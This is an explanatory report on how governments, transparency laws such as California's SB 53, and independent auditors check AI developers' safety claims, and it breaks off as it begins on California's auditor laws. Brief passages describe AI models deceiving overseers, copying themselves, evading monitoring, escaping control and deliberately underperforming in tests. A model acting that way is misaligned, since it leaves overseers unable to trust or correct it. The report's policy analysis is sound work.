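# Government evaluation bodies, transparency obligations and third-party audits of AI developers

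## Who checks the safety claims of AI developers

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish claims about how they tested these models and what dangers they found. Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies that run their own tests, some legislatures have passed laws that require developers to publish how they manage risk, and private auditors have begun to offer their services. Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, whereas each law sets its own threshold of computing power and revenue.

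AI developers make most of their safety claims in two documents. A frontier AI framework sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A transparency report, which developers often call a model card or system card, accompanies a new model and describes it and its safety tests. A law that requires either document imposes a transparency obligation.

### What the developer knows and others don't

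The developer's staff chose the training data, ran the safety tests, saw the ones that went badly and decided which results to print. A hospital buying the model, or a legislator drafting a bill about it, sees the product and the developer's own account. Suppose that account gives a refusal rate of 98% for requests for help with a weapon. The reader usually can't tell how hard the testers tried to get round the refusals, or whether they tested the version now on sale. Brundage and colleagues add that outsiders can't see whether a company softened or withheld an unfavourable finding. (Some of the paper's nearly fifty authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in there being more of this work.)

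The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that most evaluations of the most advanced AI systems took place inside the top AI companies, and that "governments and any external parties are unable to verify the results". Campaigners were still making the same complaint in September 2026, when the pressure group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. Their letter said that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into whether companies were keeping "even their own commitments" (ARI, 2026). The signatories wanted binding federal standards and offered no measurements to support this claim, so the letter is better evidence of distrust than of how much outsiders can see.

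Some of the secrecy is justified. A full description of a safeguard helps anyone trying to break it, and developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make biological or chemical weapons. Because developers can't safely publish everything, there is a case for letting trusted people examine unpublished material.

### Three kinds of checker

In-house evaluators are testers on an organisation's own staff. At a developer, they can have access to nearly everything, including the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour), the training records and the colleagues who made the decisions. But they also answer to a company that wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep to a launch date. Even when nobody acts in bad faith, a close-knit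 team can talk itself out of its doubts.

Government evaluation bodies employ in-house evaluators too. Their salaries don't depend on a product launch, but they see only what a developer agrees to show them, which may include a model that hasn't been released to the public. Their access to very sensitive knowledge is an advantage that no company can easily copy. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations involving national security, because these draw on such knowledge. For example, evaluators need to know the correct answer to check a model's advice about a nerve agent.

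Academic and independent researchers usually have the same access to a product as any customer. That can be enough to find real faults. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) cites Bloomberg's audit of the image generator Stable Diffusion, studies of discrimination in the delivery of online adverts, and an audit of how YouTube leads viewers towards radical material, all of which got results with limited access. The same paper notes that such work often runs into legal constraints, so researchers ask for a safe harbour, a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith research from lawsuits or the loss of an account. None of these examples involved an unreleased model, which a researcher with an ordinary account could not have studied.

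Outside auditors are private organisations, commercial or non-profit, that a developer admits under a confidentiality agreement. They can in principle see internal documents and interview staff. The two sides set the terms case by case in contracts they rarely publish, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is made public afterwards. When the developer pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid displeasing it. Brundage and colleagues want the field to explore other ways of paying auditors, together with cooling-off periods for people who move between a developer and an auditor.

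An AI developer's own staff know the most about its systems but have the least credibility, while researchers with no tie to the company often lack the access they need to judge the risk. Government testing and outside audits are two attempts to combine some access with some independence.

### Tests, evaluations and audits

People in the field use words like "test" and "audit" loosely, which can benefit a company because "audited" sounds better than "tried out". A test is a single procedure with a recorded result, such as measuring a car's braking distance on a wet road, or asking a model for instructions to build a bomb and noting whether it refuses.

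An evaluation is wider. Brundage and colleagues use the word for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. A product-testing laboratory evaluates a car when it puts braking, crash and steering results together into a judgement of how safe the car is. For AI models the UK government's founding paper listed four areas to evaluate:

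- capabilities that could help someone do harm, for example with cyberattacks or biology
- effects on society, such as biased outputs and manipulation
- how well the system's safeguards withstand attack
- abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving the people in charge or copying itself

Tests of a model by people independent of its developer are usually called third-party evaluations, whether the testers come from a government, a university or a private firm.

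In an audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. For example, an accountant compares a company's books with accounting rules and signs an opinion that shareholders can rely on. An audit ends in a written conclusion and can include tests, but it also covers matters that testing a model cannot reveal. A model may pass every test while its developer leaves the weights poorly guarded against theft or runs a more dangerous version internally.

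Audits also differ in how much they establish. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust, while at the highest the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice at level one and concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### Black-box and non-public access

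A checker's conclusions depend on what the checker can see. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs to a model and read the outputs, just as a restaurant diner can test the kitchen only by ordering, perhaps asking for the same dish ten times or for a version without nuts. Non-public access covers whatever ordinary users can't see, including model internals, unreleased versions, records and staff. A food inspector has this kind of access when she opens the fridge, reads the cleaning log and questions the cook.

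*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and the minimum that any auditor needs. It still allows tests that would be hard to run on people. An auditor looking for discrimination in hiring can have a model decide the same case a thousand times in an afternoon with one detail changed, but can't easily have a firm's managers do so. The auditor can also reuse the same questions after the model is redesigned.

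Black-box access, which lets an auditor see only a model's inputs and outputs, doesn't reveal why the model behaves as it does or anything the auditor didn't think to ask about. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for two further kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's internal activity or retrain it slightly to see what it can do. Outside-the-box access provides contextual information beyond the model itself. The voluntary external audits publicly known at the time had mainly examined inputs and outputs.

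Some forms of access fall between black-box and white-box. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses "grey-box" for a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word a model picks, and "de facto white-box" for access that lets the evaluator run any process on the model without being able to copy it. De facto white-box access matters in negotiations because developers' usual objection to opening up a model is that somebody might steal it. Even "white-box" has no fixed meaning, since one of these papers equates it with full access and another notes that it typically excludes the training data.

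Pre-deployment testing takes place before a developer releases a model to customers or the public, when the developer can still fix the problems testers find. Testers who receive only the finished product, with its safety training and filters in place, learn little about what the model could do if someone removed those safeguards.

### How governments became testers

The first government evaluation body grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. He recalled that the pace "was surprising even to them". That November he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries, the European Union and a group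 of AI companies agreed there that it was important to test new models together. The governments also recognised that they had a growing role in making sure external evaluations happen, before and after release.

Also on 2 November, the UK launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI). According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, this made permanent the existing Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months learning to evaluate frontier AI models.

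The United States placed its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, after a 2023 executive order by President Biden. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release and would suggest safety improvements to the companies in close collaboration with its British counterpart. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the US body had renegotiated those agreements and added others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

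Japan, Canada and Singapore had founded institutes by mid-2024, and an international network followed. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Most of these bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Kyle (2025), the British technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that AISI would become the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials. He wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that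 "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

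The American body has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The centre's tasks, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match those of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

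The earlier renamings came with a change in priorities. The British founding paper of 2023 listed biased outputs and effects on democracy among the first things to evaluate. The American list now names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A developer may make claims about its model's fairness or its effect on users' mental health, but these are not what government testers now prioritize.

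### Testers without the power to compel

The UK government wrote from the start that its institute, AISI, "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI still has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. Developers' willingness to cooperate with AISI can come under outside pressure. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them.

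The European Union is the main exception. Its AI Office does similar technical work but is also a regulator. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, the office can request information from developers and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act.

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, drew a parallel with Parliament's early laws protecting children in factories. He recalled that these laws achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate, at first just four people for thousands of mills. AISI has over a hundred technical experts, but unlike the factory inspectors, who had a law to enforce, they need an invitation from developers.

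### What accountability requires

A developer is accountable when it must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Each of these elements can fail separately. A company that publishes a long transparency report has explained itself, but nobody can judge its conduct if nobody can check the report. A government tester who reports a flaw only to the developer may well make the model safer, but this doesn't help customers and legislators hold the company accountable. Consequences can come from someone other than the checker, such as a regulator that imposes a fine, an insurer that refuses cover or a customer that switches to a competitor.

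Four questions apply to any evidence about developers' accountability, whether it comes from a government laboratory, a university or an auditor's report. Did the developer publish a claim specific enough to be proved wrong? Did someone independent check it, and with what access? Did the checker report the result to people outside the company? Did the developer, or anyone with power over it, then act differently?

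## The argument for combining publication with independent checks

Those four questions come from an argument with four steps. A developer publishes a specific claim about a model or about its own conduct. A checker compares the claim with the model, or with what the company does in practice. The result reaches someone with power over the developer. The developer then fixes the problem or faces consequences. The argument needs both publication and checking, because readers have little more reason to trust an unchecked claim than an advertisement, and a checker with no claim to compare against can find faults but can't show that the developer broke a promise.

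### From a claim to a consequence

If a developer writes only that it tests its models rigorously, nobody can prove it wrong. Suppose it instead promises not to release any model that helps a novice make a nerve agent, and describes the test it will use. An in-house evaluator under pressure to sign off early can point to the promise. Government testers know which danger to look for and can repeat the test with questions the developer hasn't seen. An academic with an ordinary account can at least check whether the released model refuses such requests, and an auditor can compare the company's records with what it promised.

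A specific promise can also help employees who report a breach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) notes that whistleblower laws often cover only reports of illegal conduct, and a company that releases a model against its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. SB 53, the transparency law that California passed later that year, holds developers to the commitments they publish, which should make more of these breaches illegal. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. An in-house evaluator who doesn't qualify can still cite a published promise, but takes a greater risk in doing so.

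Critics think SB 53 is weakest at the next step, checking. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on news stories, whistleblowers' tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Publication does at least make checking easier, because checkers can pick the claims that suit their access. Academics can test claims that need only a normal account, auditors can check those that need the company's internal records, and a government body with a small staff can concentrate on claims that look doubtful or dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues argue that thousands of outsiders are willing to probe these models, a larger and more varied group than any company team. Companies' terms of service often forbid such research, so in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates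 signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour.

People other than the developer may need to know what a checker finds. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a trick for getting past one model's safeguards often works on other companies' models too. If an image generator readily produces child abuse imagery, the people who maintain its training data should look for real abuse images there, and firms that have built apps on the model should test their own products. They can't act on the finding if the checker tells only the developer. Publication also lets readers see the terms of the check. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose how long outside testers had, who paid them and whether they were free to speak, because readers may otherwise mistake a brief test for a guarantee of safety.

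Finally, someone has to act on the findings. An in-house evaluator can usually appeal only to managers, and a government tester without legal powers can only advise. Once a finding is public, an attorney general can use it to seek a statutory penalty and an injured customer can cite it in court. Brundage and colleagues add that insurers could act too. Some insurers now exclude harms from AI altogether because they can't estimate the risk, but they could offer better terms to companies whose models have passed an audit. If nobody acts, companies disclose more and more but nothing substantial changes, which some scholars call "transparency washing".

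### "Trust but verify"

The best-known statement of the argument is the California Report, which grew out of a failed bill. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which aimed in part to make developers' safety practices more transparent. That month he also asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. Their report, published in June 2025, takes no position on particular bills.

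The argument starts from the premise that developers know more about their models than any regulator, so policy should draw on that knowledge by requiring them to publish it. Developers also profit from the models, so somebody else should test what they publish. Bommasani and colleagues treat transparency as a means to accountability that is "often insufficient and requires supplementary verification mechanisms". They expect responsible companies to benefit as well. A developer has better evidence to show a court if outsiders have verified its safety practices, and rivals that neglect safety will be easier to identify.

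The report's main historical example is tobacco. By the early 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society reported that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they emphasised uncertainty. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". The first federal rule, in 1966, required a single line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for this instead of anything stronger. Much of what they knew came out only through litigation. Four companies settled that litigation with 52 states and territories in 1998, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

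Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency alone is not enough, because companies can distort public understanding even when good evidence is available, and that independent verification is needed too. Their historical examples support the first claim better than the second. In the first example, independent scientists had already done the checking by 1954. The companies had not disclosed their internal findings, and the government was unwilling to act on the evidence it had, so the failure came mostly after the check. The second example is similar. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, and academics independently reached similar projections, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Both cases are strong evidence that firms with money at stake may misstate what they know, but weaker evidence that a third-party check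 would have changed the outcome.

Bommasani and colleagues say they don't attribute the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI developers, and they include more encouraging cases such as building codes and seat belts. They chose all these examples for their lessons, so the examples can't show how often disclosure and verification succeed.

The Carnegie Endowment restated the argument in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 after a year of experience with SB 53. The endorsement was hardly independent, since Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports and Cuéllar, who has since moved to Anthropic, also worked on both. The new report gives more weight to learning. Governments face what it calls an "evidence dilemma", because regulating early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, developers design their own safety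 practices and disclose the evidence for them, which gives legislators something to base later laws on. Ziosi and colleagues write that government bodies have the power to verify the developers' claims, which is hard to reconcile with ARI's complaint that the law contains no systematic verification. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because *Trust but Verify* also concludes that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models.

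### Why a company might publish bad news

Economists have argued that no law should be needed to make companies disclose information. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the steps. The company with the best news discloses it. Customers then infer that the silent companies have something worse, so the company with the next best news discloses too, and the process continues until staying silent hurts a company as much as disclosing bad news would.

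In a hypothetical market, five developers have safeguards that stop 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of attacks. Customers who know these figures, but not which developer each belongs to, will assume that every developer stops the average, 50%. The developer at 90% therefore gains by publishing its figure. The other four now average 40%, so the developer at 70% publishes too, which lowers the average of the remaining three to 30%. The developer at 50% then publishes for the same reason, followed by the one at 30%, and customers can infer that the last developer stops only 10%.

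For this to work, customers must be able to rely on the figures. If the developer at 10% can also publish "90%" without being detected, customers have no reason to believe the honest 90%, and the process never starts. In *Disclosure*, a review of research on disclosure laws, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) distinguish information that can be verified from information that can't. A laboratory can confirm a restaurant's calorie counts or a car's fuel economy, but nobody can confirm that a doctor who earns a fee for referring a patient to a clinical trial sincerely believes the patient suits it. They conclude that a law requiring people to disclose unverifiable information would be useless for correcting an imbalance of knowledge. Many claims about AI safety could in principle be verified, as fuel economy can, but at present only people with access to the model or the company can do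 the measuring.

When buyers can't tell good safeguards from bad, careful developers are at a disadvantage. Brundage and colleagues warn of adverse selection, in which responsible developers pay for expensive safety work while less careful rivals make similar claims for less. Independent checks would let careful developers prove that their safeguards are better.

*Silence is Safest* examines another reason companies may stay silent, which is that they don't know what their audience wants to hear. AI developers are often in that position. For example, news that a developer's model is excellent at finding software flaws might attract a security firm but alarm a regulator. Companies' behaviour also suggests that they don't expect disclosure to help them. In 1998 the US National Restaurant Association fought a rule that would make restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades,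 although under the 1981 theory all but the dirtiest restaurants should have wanted to display theirs.

Even a buyer who would gain from an independent check may not pay for one. Loewenstein and colleagues observe that if one customer buys information about a product and then decides against it, others can learn from that decision for free. Each has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay, so the market produces too little information. This is an argument for public testing, or at least for public funding of tests. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a salesman who shows a customer a chart of one furnace's lifetime costs. A sensible customer asks about the charts the salesman did not show. A transparency obligation can require the seller to produce those too, but somebody still has to check that their figures are right.

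### A public body between the regulator and the company

The attorney general of California can take a developer to court but has no laboratory for testing models, while AISI can test models but has no enforcement power. Political scientists have a model for arrangements that combine testing with enforcement. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship between a regulator that sets rules, a target whose behaviour the regulator wants to change, and an intermediary that helps the regulator change it. The intermediary can be a private firm, a charity or another public body.

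Regulators use intermediaries to supply what they lack themselves, which Abbott and colleagues list as operational capacity (including access to the target), expertise, independence and legitimacy. A government evaluation body can offer a regulator technical expertise and, because it doesn't sell AI models, some independence from the industry. Bommasani and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which American states would rely on federal AI institutions to run standardised risk evaluations.

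A regulator doesn't have to appoint its intermediaries. It can require companies to publish information, expecting campaigners to use it to press the companies to obey the rules. Academics who test a developer's published claims also act as intermediaries, whether or not any official has asked them to.

Intermediaries create problems of their own. Abbott and colleagues note that an intermediary may be independent on paper but depend on the target for resources, much as AISI relies on developers' goodwill. In a companion article, *Enriching the RIT Framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) stress the importance of who selects the intermediary and how. Some intermediaries also become too powerful to discipline. Kruck (2017) examines credit rating agencies, private firms whose grades even powerful governments try hard to protect, and asks how they acquired "such arguably excessive power"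 and why it has lasted.

### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented figures shows how good a check must be to change a company's behaviour. Suppose a developer gains 10 by skipping a safeguard, perhaps because it can launch a month earlier, and loses 40 if it is caught, but keeps the gain either way. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, the developer can expect to make 10 − 40*p* by skipping, which is positive as long as *p* is below 25%.

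| Arrangement | Chance of getting caught | Expected cost | Expected profit from skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reports its own lapses | 5% | 2 | 8 |
| An auditor finds 40% of lapses and reports them all | 40% | 16 | −6 |
| The same auditor reports only half of what it finds | 20% | 8 | 2 |

The auditor in the last two rows has the same skill and access, but skipping becomes profitable again solely because it reports fewer of the lapses it finds. Researchers have studied how far auditors' incentives affect their honesty in a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. A regulator that acts on only half of an honest auditor's reports would have the same effect. The chance of a penalty is the chance that the auditor finds the lapse, times the chance that it reports the lapse, times the chance that somebody acts on the report, so weakness at one step can cancel good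 work at another.

Raising the penalty can make up for weak detection, within limits. The penalty would have to exceed 50 to deter the developer if the chance of getting caught were 20%, and 200 under self-reporting.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) develops a fuller version of this logic for "machine unlearning", the removal of particular data from a trained model. In the paper, the company weighs the model's usefulness against the expected fine and the loss it will suffer if an inspection forces it to remove the data. The auditor chooses how much to inspect while trying to save money for future work, and neither side sees the other's choice in advance. The calculation assumes that the auditor already knows certain facts about the model, for example from registries under the EU's AI Act, so disclosure supplies part of what the auditor needs to decide how much to inspect.

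Both calculations assume that the company knows the odds and weighs them carefully. A developer in a close race might value the extra month at far more than 10, and a fine can't take more than the company owns.

### Objections to relying on publication

Critics of transparency doubt that disclosure helps the people it is meant for. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, have argued that people can see inside a system without understanding it or having any power to change it. Loewenstein and colleagues review psychological research showing that people have limited attention, ignore many disclosures, and often take advice at face value even when the adviser has an obvious interest. Disclosure can also make advisers behave worse, because those who have admitted a conflict of interest may feel free to act on it.

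Supporters of disclosure reply that it can work even if the public never reads it. Loewenstein and colleagues, who all favour disclosure, find that where it helps, it often does so by changing the behaviour of the company that discloses. American employers must tell workers about hazardous chemicals, and the rule appears to affect employers' decisions more than workers'. It has more effect where a union can interpret the complicated information. On this view, a long transparency report needs only a few expert readers, provided that the developer expects them to read it closely and speak up. Bommasani and colleagues answer the charge of transparency washing in a similar way, by asking for a concrete plan for how people will use the information. These replies are fair, but they make the case for publication depend on having checkers in place.

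A second objection is that developers have good reasons to keep important facts secret, such as the danger of helping attackers. Brundage and colleagues also expect public information to become less useful for judging risk. Developers may run their most dangerous models only inside the company or release them to a few chosen customers, so nobody else can test them. Future systems may combine several models in ways that the final answers don't reveal, and some may deliberately perform badly in tests.

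Brundage and colleagues see this as a reason for audits. A few auditors could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, then publish a summary and give the full report to the board and, in some cases, a regulator. Bommasani and colleagues add that much secrecy protects nothing. A company gives away little by publishing what its competitors already know, and it can describe a general type of risk without explaining how to exploit a particular weakness. They doubt that AI companies have reached the point where more openness must compromise security or trade secrets. Confidential checks still leave the public relying on someone's word, the auditor's instead of the company's, so much depends on whether the auditor is competent and free to report bad news.

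### Objections to relying on checkers

Auditors have missed enormous frauds, including those at the energy company Enron and the German payments firm Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues cite both cases and describe a lasting "expectations gap" between the public, which thinks an audit rules out fraud, and auditors, who promise much less. A clean audit may then do harm by encouraging people to rely on a company they would otherwise have watched. In 2012 a fire killed workers at a factory in Karachi that accredited private auditors had recently certified. AI audits face the added problem that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

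In reply, Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state how much assurance it offers and the conditions under which its conclusions hold. The conclusions would lapse automatically when those conditions changed, which could happen within days if the company updated its model. They also propose an official body to audit the auditors. These remedies seem sensible, but they are designed for an auditing profession that doesn't exist yet. Funding is a more immediate problem. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the non-profit evaluator METR relied on credits that OpenAI paid for when it investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

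Government testers don't need a developer's fee, but industry or politicians may capture them, so that they serve the interests they should be checking. A testing body that will need a company's cooperation again has a reason to soften its criticism of the company's current model. Declaring the body independent doesn't settle the matter. *The independence of regulatory authorities* argues that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a regulator to be independent in practice, whether from politicians or from the companies it oversees.

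Defenders of the combined approach answer that no single checker should have a monopoly, but they disagree about who should do most of the work. Brundage and colleagues favour mainly private auditors under public oversight, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and because it would spread power among institutions that fail in different ways. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, would involve public bodies directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to the model's internals. They would leave most audits of governance and security, along with black-box tests, to private firms.

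Stein and colleagues base their argument on nine industries, mostly in the United States, including nuclear cybersecurity and aviation. They found that public bodies tend to be more involved where the risks are severe and uncertain, the information is sensitive and checking is expensive. They didn't measure whether the audits worked, so the pattern shows what governments have chosen to do, which may not be what works. They roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this work.

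Having several checkers is a good defence against the capture of any one of them, but the defence is weak if they all need the developer's permission to carry out checks, because a developer that dislikes the results can then refuse them all.

### Voluntary checks or binding approval

Some people value outside checks but oppose making them compulsory. Albergotti's *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* (2026) responds to a new Californian law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), AI auditors that the state designates as competent and independent. He argues that such laws go out of date almost immediately, at a time when people already question whether oversight of AI is affordable or even possible. Legislators may also not yet understand the work they want to regulate. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*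 (2026) describes lawmakers who want mandatory audits as still learning what evaluators do.

Voluntary checks have a respectable precedent. Makers of consumer goods pay Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation, to certify their products, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies will opt in to such schemes if customers avoid uncertified goods. This works only if buyers care about the danger, as someone choosing a toaster cares about fire. The victims of an attack planned with an AI model may never have been its developer's customers, so the developer could lose little business by neglecting that risk. Voluntary schemes also let the worst companies stay out, while those that take part bear the cost.

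AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, shares Albergotti's concern about speed but reaches a different conclusion. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that makes companies publish and follow their own commitments doesn't need amending each time the technology changes, although it lets them choose how much to commit to.

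At the other end, some think that a developer should have to obtain permission before releasing a dangerous model. The idea was once respectable in the industry. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models around the time of the Bletchley summit. Opinion has since moved towards requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. The argument for approval is that penalties work by making companies fear the consequences, which is little use if the harm is irreversible or far larger than the company could pay for. Binding approval requires a check before release, and a developer that fails it can't release the model.

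In 1937, a drug called sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people in the United States, and the law then began to require approval before drugs could be sold. After the thalidomide tragedy of 1957 to 1961, the law also required drugs to be shown to work. Supporters of approval for AI would rather introduce it before a comparable disaster.

The main difficulty with requiring approval is deciding what should count as a pass. Drug regulators can ask for randomised trials, but Bommasani and colleagues described the methods for evaluating AI models in 2025 as "nascent and ad hoc". An official who relies on poor tests will approve some dangerous models and reject some safe ones. Those who favour publication and checks see them as a way to develop better tests before giving anyone a veto. Supporters of approval can reply that developers will keep releasing models while the tests improve. But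 a veto based on poor tests offers little protection. Regulators had to certify the Boeing 737 MAX before it could carry passengers, and Brundage and colleagues blame its two fatal crashes partly on excessive reliance on the manufacturer's own certification.

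## What laws require developers to publish and to have audited

No American state requires frontier developers to get approval before releasing a model, and neither does the European Union for general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois instead require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and penalise them for breaking or misstating their own commitments. Only Illinois also requires an independent audit, starting in 2028. The EU has a regulator that can demand documents and test a model itself.

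### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties, and all of the fines, apply only to large developers.

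The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The risk counts only if the model would do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover a hiring tool that discriminates against women, even on a large scale.

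A large developer has to publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its protection of unreleased weights against theft, and its use of third parties to assess risks. The developer sets the thresholds itself, but it must comply with the framework it publishes. It can change the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

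Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model. A frontier developer with revenue below the threshold need only give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. If it used no outside evaluators, it can meet that last requirement by saying so. An ordinary system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information.

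State officials receive some material that the public doesn't. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it results in death or injury, or in harm on the catastrophic scale. But if a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, the developer must report it even if nobody has been hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. California's public records law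 doesn't apply to any of these reports. From January 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals once a year.

SB 53 doesn't appoint anyone to check the claims developers publish. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, fails to file a required incident report, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or doesn't follow its own framework. To win, the attorney general has to find out what the company did, but the statute gives no power to test models or inspect a developer's records.

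An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to assess whether they followed their own safety protocols, with the results going to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The committee's analysis of the 2025 bill, *SB 53*, was written while the bill still contained the audit clause, which would have taken effect in 2030. Legislators removed the clause before the bill passed, and also dropped auditing requirements from bills on health care and companion chatbots.

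### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither obliges a developer to hire one.

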